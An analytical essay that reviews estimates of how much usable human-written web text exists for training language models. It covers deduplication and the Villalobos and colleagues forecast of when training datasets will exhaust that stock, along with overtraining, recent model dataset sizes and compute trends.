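FineWeb shows how much text deduplication can remove. Basic filtering of 96 Common Crawl snapshots left 36 trillion tokens of English text. Penedo and colleagues then removed near-duplicates, meaning documents at least about 75% similar. Deduplicating each snapshot separately left 20 trillion tokens, which further filters reduced to the published 15 trillion. Deduplicating across all snapshots left only 4 trillion.

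Much of this ninefold reduction comes from repeated captures of the same address, which the estimate of the indexed web already excludes. If Common Crawl's average of just over three captures per address holds for the filtered pages, text shared between different addresses accounts for the remaining factor of about 2.6. This split is rough because Common Crawl may revisit good pages more often than bad ones.

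Two studies from 2026 also found heavy duplication, although neither isolates copies at different addresses. Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues (2026), in *RefinedGAW*, extracted text from 786 million page captures in 26 crawls of German academic websites. Only 111 million texts were unique, even though they removed only exact copies from the web pages. For their Tamil model, Kumaresan and colleagues combined public datasets that held an estimated 65.5 billion tokens of Tamil. After removing near-duplicates, they had 18.6 billion tokens of native Tamil, or about 16 billion after allowing for sentences that appeared in several sources. An earlier estimate based on exact matching was 45 billion. The main cause of the duplication in the Tamil data was that many of the datasets came from the same few web crawls, so this case mostly shows that adding up published dataset sizes is misleading.

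Removing every duplicate doesn't necessarily make text better for training. When Penedo and colleagues trained a model on a sample of the fully deduplicated FineWeb text, it did little better than one trained on text that hadn't been deduplicated. In one snapshot from 2013, the text that remained, a tenth of the original, produced a worse model than the text they had removed, because it contained more advertisements and lists of keywords. Good pages tend to stay online and get copied, so *FineWeb2* (2025), which extends the method to other languages, removes duplicates and then repeats some documents according to how many copies they had.

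But if a dataset contains duplicates, its token count already includes some of the benefit of repetition. FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens contain at most about 4 trillion tokens of distinct text, so one epoch is roughly equivalent to four passes over that text. Multiplying FineWeb's size by five to account for repetition would give 75 trillion tokens. But that multiplier is based on 5.6 epochs, which for FineWeb would be about 21 passes over the distinct text. Under Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, those passes are equivalent to only 49 trillion tokens. The 2024 paper may double count repetition in the same way, to the extent that Google's index contains duplicates.

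The stock can also be estimated from measurements of distinct text. Su and colleagues found 4.4 trillion tokens of distinct text in the English part of Common Crawl, counting all five quality levels. If pages in other languages hold as much distinct text on average, dividing by the 45% of pages that are in English gives about 10 trillion tokens for all of Common Crawl. Google's index has 3.3 times as many pages as Common Crawl has unique addresses, so the indexed web would hold about 33 trillion distinct tokens. Allowing for repetition in training would raise this to between 100 and 160 trillion, well below 400 trillion and near the bottom of Epoch's interval. This estimate is probably low, because removing near-duplicates also discards revised pages with some new content. The estimate also assumes that the rest of Google's index resembles Common Crawl.

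### An outside estimate

The blog Educating Silicon separately estimated that the web contains 60 to 160 trillion tokens of high-quality text, before counting any gain from training on the same text more than once. This is within the range of 51 to 204 trillion implied by the 2024 paper.

The agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it seems. The blog starts with FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens and adds 18 trillion for other languages in Common Crawl. The rest is a guess about pages that Common Crawl misses, based on what the blog calls "extremely crude reasoning". Full deduplication would leave only 3 to 4 trillion tokens of FineWeb, but the blog uses the larger figure because developers train on that version. Both estimates therefore include duplicates and could be too high for the same reason. The comparison is more useful for checking the quality discount, because the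 blog's figure depends on text that passed actual filters.

### Text that owners withhold

Villalobos and colleagues also don't model restrictions on crawling. Website owners can ask crawlers to stay away, block them, or forbid AI training in their terms of use. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) describes a rapid decline in the web data available for AI as such restrictions spread.

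If the owners of a quarter of the usable text withheld it, the effective stock would fall from 400 to 300 trillion tokens. This loss is small compared with the fourfold uncertainty about quality, unless the withheld text is much better than average, which is plausible for news sites and publishers. New restrictions can't remove pages from archives that developers already hold, although they may affect whether developers can lawfully use those pages, so the restrictions should reduce the growth of the stock more than its present size.

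## Projecting dataset growth and the date of full use

Villalobos and colleagues compared the effective stock, about 400 trillion tokens, with a forecast of training dataset sizes. As in 2022, they projected these sizes from both the past trend and expected computing power, but this time they combined the two projections. Their median estimate for the date of full use was 2028.

### Extending the past trend

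Villalobos and colleagues took about 80 large language models from Epoch's database, published between 2010 and 2024, and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of dataset size over time. They found that datasets had grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year, or 0.38 orders of magnitude. They refitted the line to random resamples of the models to get a 95% interval of 1.9 to 3.0 a year, or 0.27 to 0.48 orders of magnitude.

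The projection starts from 10 trillion tokens in 2024, a round figure for the largest datasets of the time. Databricks had reported 12 trillion for its model DBRX, and Meta 15 trillion for Llama 3. If nothing slowed the trend, datasets would pass 1,000 trillion tokens in 2029, about twice the estimate for the indexed web before filtering.

### Working back from computing power

More text is only useful to a developer who can afford to train on it. The other projection therefore starts from training compute, *C*. For *N* parameters and *D* tokens, at six operations per parameter per token and the compute-optimal ratio of 20 tokens per parameter,

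$$C = 6ND \ \text{ and } \ N = \frac{D}{20} \quad\Rightarrow\quad C = \frac{6D^2}{20} \quad\Rightarrow\quad D = \sqrt{\frac{20\,C}{6}}$$

Epoch estimates that GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra were each trained with around 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the formula gives 13 trillion tokens for that amount of compute. Neither OpenAI nor Google had disclosed its dataset, so Villalobos and colleagues used this result to check that 10 trillion was a sensible starting point. Dataset size grows with the square root of compute, so a run with a thousand times more compute needs only about 32 times more text. The formula gives 408 trillion tokens at 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, so they associate full use of the stock with that amount of compute.

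For future values of *C* they used a 2022 projection by Besiroglu and colleagues, based on the growth of the largest training runs. It allows spending to rise to as much as 1% of the world's economic output, but growth eventually slows. The resulting dataset sizes follow the historical trend closely until about 2030 and then fall behind it. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, datasets would grow by a factor of about 2.2 a year (the square root of 5), close to the 2.4 of the historical trend.

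Villalobos and colleagues gave the two projections equal weight:

$$F_D = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(F_{D_H} + F_{D_C}\right)$$

*F* is the probability that the dataset is no larger than a given size, *D<sub>H</sub>* is the historical projection and *D<sub>C</sub>* is the one based on compute. In a simulation, half of the draws come from each projection. If one gave 500 trillion tokens and the other 2,000 trillion, the mixture would give each an equal chance rather than average them, so their disagreement would widen the forecast. Villalobos and colleagues explain that the historical projection is simpler but seems to conflict with reasonable assumptions about compute, and that a mixture represents their uncertainty well. The equal weights are a judgement, but they matter little before 2030.

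### Finding the crossing date

We can find the median date by hand. Datasets have to grow 40-fold, from 10 to 400 trillion tokens:

$$t = \frac{\log_{10}(400/10)}{0.38} \approx 4.2\ \text{years}$$

Counting from 2024, this gives 2028. Allowing the stock to grow by 5% a year adds only about three months.

The published 80% interval, 2026 to 2032, also follows roughly from the inputs. The table shows how many years after 2024 the stock would be fully used, for Epoch's range of effective stocks and the 95% range of growth rates.

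| Effective stock, trillions of tokens | 1.9 times a year | 2.4 times a year | 3.0 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.7 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| 400 | 5.9 | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 7.4 | 5.3 | 4.2 |

The most extreme combinations of stock and growth rate give dates of 2026 and 2031. At the central growth rate, a tenfold error in the stock moves the date by 2.6 years. With the stock fixed at 400 trillion tokens, going from the slowest growth rate to the fastest moves it by the same amount, so a modest error in the growth rate matters as much as a very large error in the stock.

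The paper's two projections count tokens differently, which creates a problem for the comparison that the paper doesn't discuss. Our World in Data (2026), which republishes Epoch's figures, explains that they count each data point once, however often the model sees it. In the compute formula, *D* is every token processed, including repeats, as Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un’intelligenza artificiale?* (2026) points out. The effective stock of 400 trillion tokens also counts repeated use, and only about 100 trillion of them are distinct, so a dataset of distinct tokens could never reach 400 trillion. On the historical trend, it would reach 100 trillion in late 2026, and developers would then have to start repeating everything. The 2028 date is better understood as the point when about four passes over all the usable text would no longer be enough.

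### Overtraining

A compute-optimal model performs best for its training compute, but the developer also pays whenever someone uses it. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a smaller model is cheaper to run, and extra training text can make up for much of the lost size. With *k* times the usual number of tokens per parameter, the formula becomes

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{20\,k\,C}{6}}$$

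Overtraining by a factor of 5 therefore takes √5, or about 2.2, times as much text at equal compute, and overtraining by a factor of 100 takes ten times as much. On the historical trend, datasets grow by these factors in 0.9 and 2.6 years. This agrees with the dates Epoch AI gives for full use, 2027 with fivefold overtraining and 2025 with hundredfold. Fivefold overtraining should also cut the compute at full use to a fifth, or 10²⁸ FLOP. The paper's figure is 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but by its own formula a model trained with that much compute would use only about 316 trillion tokens.

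To see how much overtraining would pay, Villalobos and colleagues built a small model of a developer maximising profit:

$$\text{maximise}\quad I(P - 2N) - 6ND \qquad \text{with}\quad 6ND + 2NI = C_0, \quad I = I_0\,L^{-r}P^{-h}$$

Customers buy *I* tokens at a price *P*, and *C*<sub>0</sub> is the total compute available for training and running the model. *L* is the reducible loss, the part of the prediction error that more parameters or text can remove. Demand rises by roughly *r* percent when the loss falls by one percent, and falls by about *h* percent when the price rises by one percent. The constant *I*<sub>0</sub> sets the overall level of demand.

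| *r* (response to quality) | *h* (response to price) | Most profitable policy |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.1 | close to compute-optimal |
| 7 | 2 | about 5 times overtrained |
| 10 | 2.4 | about 100 times overtrained at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and more at higher compute |

Villalobos and colleagues set the lower limit of *h* at 1 because customers usually spend less in total on a good when its price rises. They expected profit to grow with training compute, and since the loss of a compute-optimal model falls as about *C*<sup>−0.15</sup>, this requires *r* to be above 1/0.15, or about 7. But nobody had measured either number for language models, and raising *h* from 1.1 to 2 brings full use forward by almost a year. The model also leaves out the cost of gathering text, which should rise as text gets scarce. It shows that heavy overtraining can be profitable, but it can't be used to predict how much developers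 will overtrain.

Villalobos and colleagues considered fivefold overtraining reasonable but kept compute-optimal training as their main case, because they were most interested in the best possible performance and the largest models tend to be less overtrained than small ones. For example, Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters was overtrained by a factor of almost 100, and the 70-billion-parameter version by a factor of about 11. Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and 16 trillion training tokens, had only about twice the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters.

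### Dataset sizes in 2025

Extending the historical trend from 10 trillion tokens in 2024 gives 24 trillion in 2025 and 58 trillion in 2026. The 2025 figure can be checked against Epoch AI's table of notable language models, which runs to August 2025. The last two columns below show the results of applying the compute-optimal formula to each model's estimated training compute.

| Model | Date | Training compute, FLOP | Dataset, trillions of tokens | Formula, trillions of tokens | Dataset ÷ formula |
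|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 16 | 11 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 15 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Llama 4 Behemoth (Meta, preview) | April 2025 | 5.2 × 10²⁵ | 30 | 13 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B (Alibaba) | April 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 36 | 4.0 | 9.0 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | July 2025 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 16 | 3.2 | 5.1 |
| GLM 4.5 (Zhipu AI) | August 2025 | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 23 | 3.8 | 6.0 |

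Three of the four 2025 models are close to the trend or above it. The largest disclosed dataset grew by a factor of exactly 2.4, from 15 to 36 trillion tokens, between Llama 3 in April 2024 and Qwen3 a year later. One pair of models is weak evidence, but growth was similar over a longer period, averaging about 2.5 times a year from GPT-3 in May 2020 to Qwen3.

Epoch later estimated that language datasets grow much faster, by a factor of 3.7 (0.57 orders of magnitude) a year, which is above the 95% interval of the 2024 paper. At that rate, 10 trillion tokens would become 400 trillion before the end of 2026. Both estimates draw on the same database and reach back to about 2010, so they probably differ because they include different models. The record since GPT-3 supports the lower rate, but the published interval was evidently too narrow.

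The disclosed totals also include more than distinct human text. Llama 4's includes images and video, and developers may count repeated passages or text that a model wrote. If a third of Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens were synthetic, for example, the human-written part would be 24 trillion, which matches the trend. Epoch's table lists 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which would be more than all the usable text on the indexed web. That figure seems to be calculated from training compute. The model uses about 5 billion parameters for each token, and dividing 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP by six times that parameter count gives roughly 160 trillion. Repeated text, or compute spent on something other than reading text, would inflate the result.

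Every dataset in the table is larger than the formula predicts, and the gap is widest for some of the sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters but uses 22 billion at a time, and its training compute depends on the smaller number. It trained on about 1,600 tokens per active parameter, or 150 per parameter overall, which are about 80 and 8 times the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. That ratio comes from dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, so neither comparison reliably measures overtraining here. Still, the sparse models with the widest gaps used 4 to 9 times as much text as the formula predicts for their compute, and if the largest models do the same, full use will come earlier than 2028. Llama 4 Behemoth, which is also sparse and has the most compute in the table, used 2.3 times as much text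 as predicted.

### Training compute in 2026

For the most capable models, compute is usually the only guide to dataset size, since the leading companies don't disclose their datasets. *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l'intelligenza artificiale* (Bhatia, 2026), the Italian version of a *New York Times* article, puts the compute for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, at almost 10²⁷ operations. According to Info Data, the figure is based on Epoch AI's estimates. Epoch usually estimates compute from either the number of chips, their speed and the length of the training run, or the model's size and the amount of training data.

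The compute-optimal formula gives about 58 trillion tokens for 10²⁷ FLOP. The historical trend predicts about the same number for 2026, so compute has grown about as fast as Villalobos and colleagues expected. This match doesn't show that OpenAI used 58 trillion tokens. With the same ratio of data to compute as Llama 4 Behemoth, Astra would have needed about 130 trillion, more than the roughly 100 trillion tokens of distinct usable text.

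Training compute would have to grow another 50-fold from Astra's level to reach 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The date depends on how fast that happens:

| Yearly growth in training compute | Basis | Full use, compute-optimal | Full use, 5 times overtrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | frontier trend since 2020 | early 2029 | early 2028 |
| 3 times | GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra | early 2030 | late 2028 |
| 2.5 times | growth in new computing capacity | end of 2030 | early 2029 |

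The last rate comes from *The Epoch Brief*, where Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report that quarterly additions to the world's AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. The computing power used in a single training run can grow faster than the supply of chips only for a while, if a developer trains for longer or gives the run a larger share of its chips. All six dates are within the published range of 2026 to 2032. The dates for compute-optimal models are one to three years later than the 2028 median.

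### Compute that goes to reinforcement learning

These dates assume that developers spend nearly all training compute on learning from text, which was a fair assumption in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models until recently used about 100 times more compute for pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, than for all later training. From September 2024, developers found ways to use far more compute in the later stage, particularly for reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for solving problems. Reinforcement learning requires suitable problems and ways to check the answers, but adds little to the demand for web text.

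Epoch estimated that the new methods could cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold for the same performance. By the square-root rule, a compute-optimal model would then need about a third as much text, which would delay full use by 1.3 years on the historical trend. OpenAI seems to have made this kind of cut with GPT-5, released in August 2025, which probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimated that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training compute to continue the earlier trend. Astra's estimated total compute came close to that level a year later.

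The saving may only happen once. Epoch argued that developers can no longer scale up post-training cheaply once it takes a large part of the budget, and it correctly expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI also still uses a lot of compute for pre-training. In *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战*, 吕 (2026) reported a statement by Aidan Clark, OpenAI's research vice-president, that the company had used more than 100,000 GPUs to pre-train Astra. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how it split Astra's compute between pre-training and later stages. If half of it went to reinforcement learning, the formula would give 41 trillion tokens instead of 58 trillion, a difference of less than half a year on the historical trend.

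### What could happen after full use

Villalobos and colleagues don't expect progress to stop when datasets reach the stock. A developer with spare compute can keep the dataset fixed and make the model larger, which they call undertraining. They estimated the benefit with the scaling law

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

where *A*, *B*, *a* and *b* are constants fitted to past training runs. The first term shrinks as the model grows, but the second stays where it is if the dataset is stuck at, say, 300 trillion tokens. In a compute-optimal model the two terms are about equal, so even an infinitely large model could only halve the reducible loss. With enough new text, halving the loss would take about 2<sup>1/0.15</sup>, or 100, times more compute. This matches the paper's result that undertraining can provide the equivalent of up to two more orders of magnitude of compute-optimal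 scaling. But the developer would have to spend two to three orders of magnitude more compute to get it. The authors expected this to sustain slowing progress for three to six years before a plateau.

Finding more human text would not delay the bottleneck by much. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that adding text from social media and private messages could raise the raw stock to about 3,000 trillion tokens, but delay the bottleneck by only about a year and a half. They doubted that developers could use much of this text, because of privacy law and because competing companies hold it. They also considered paying people to write. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Even if all of it were good enough to train on, a year of this work would slightly less than double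 the distinct usable text, delaying the bottleneck by about eight or nine months.

They put more hope in synthetic data, other kinds of data such as images, and methods that learn more from the same text. The compute needed to reach a given performance had been falling by about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, though they didn't know how much of that came from better use of data. In 2024 Epoch AI expected such efforts to succeed, partly because AI companies spent far less on data than on compute and could shift money to data once it became the bottleneck. In September 2025, Epoch AI still listed shortages of good pre-training text and of reinforcement learning tasks among the things that might slow the growth of training compute.
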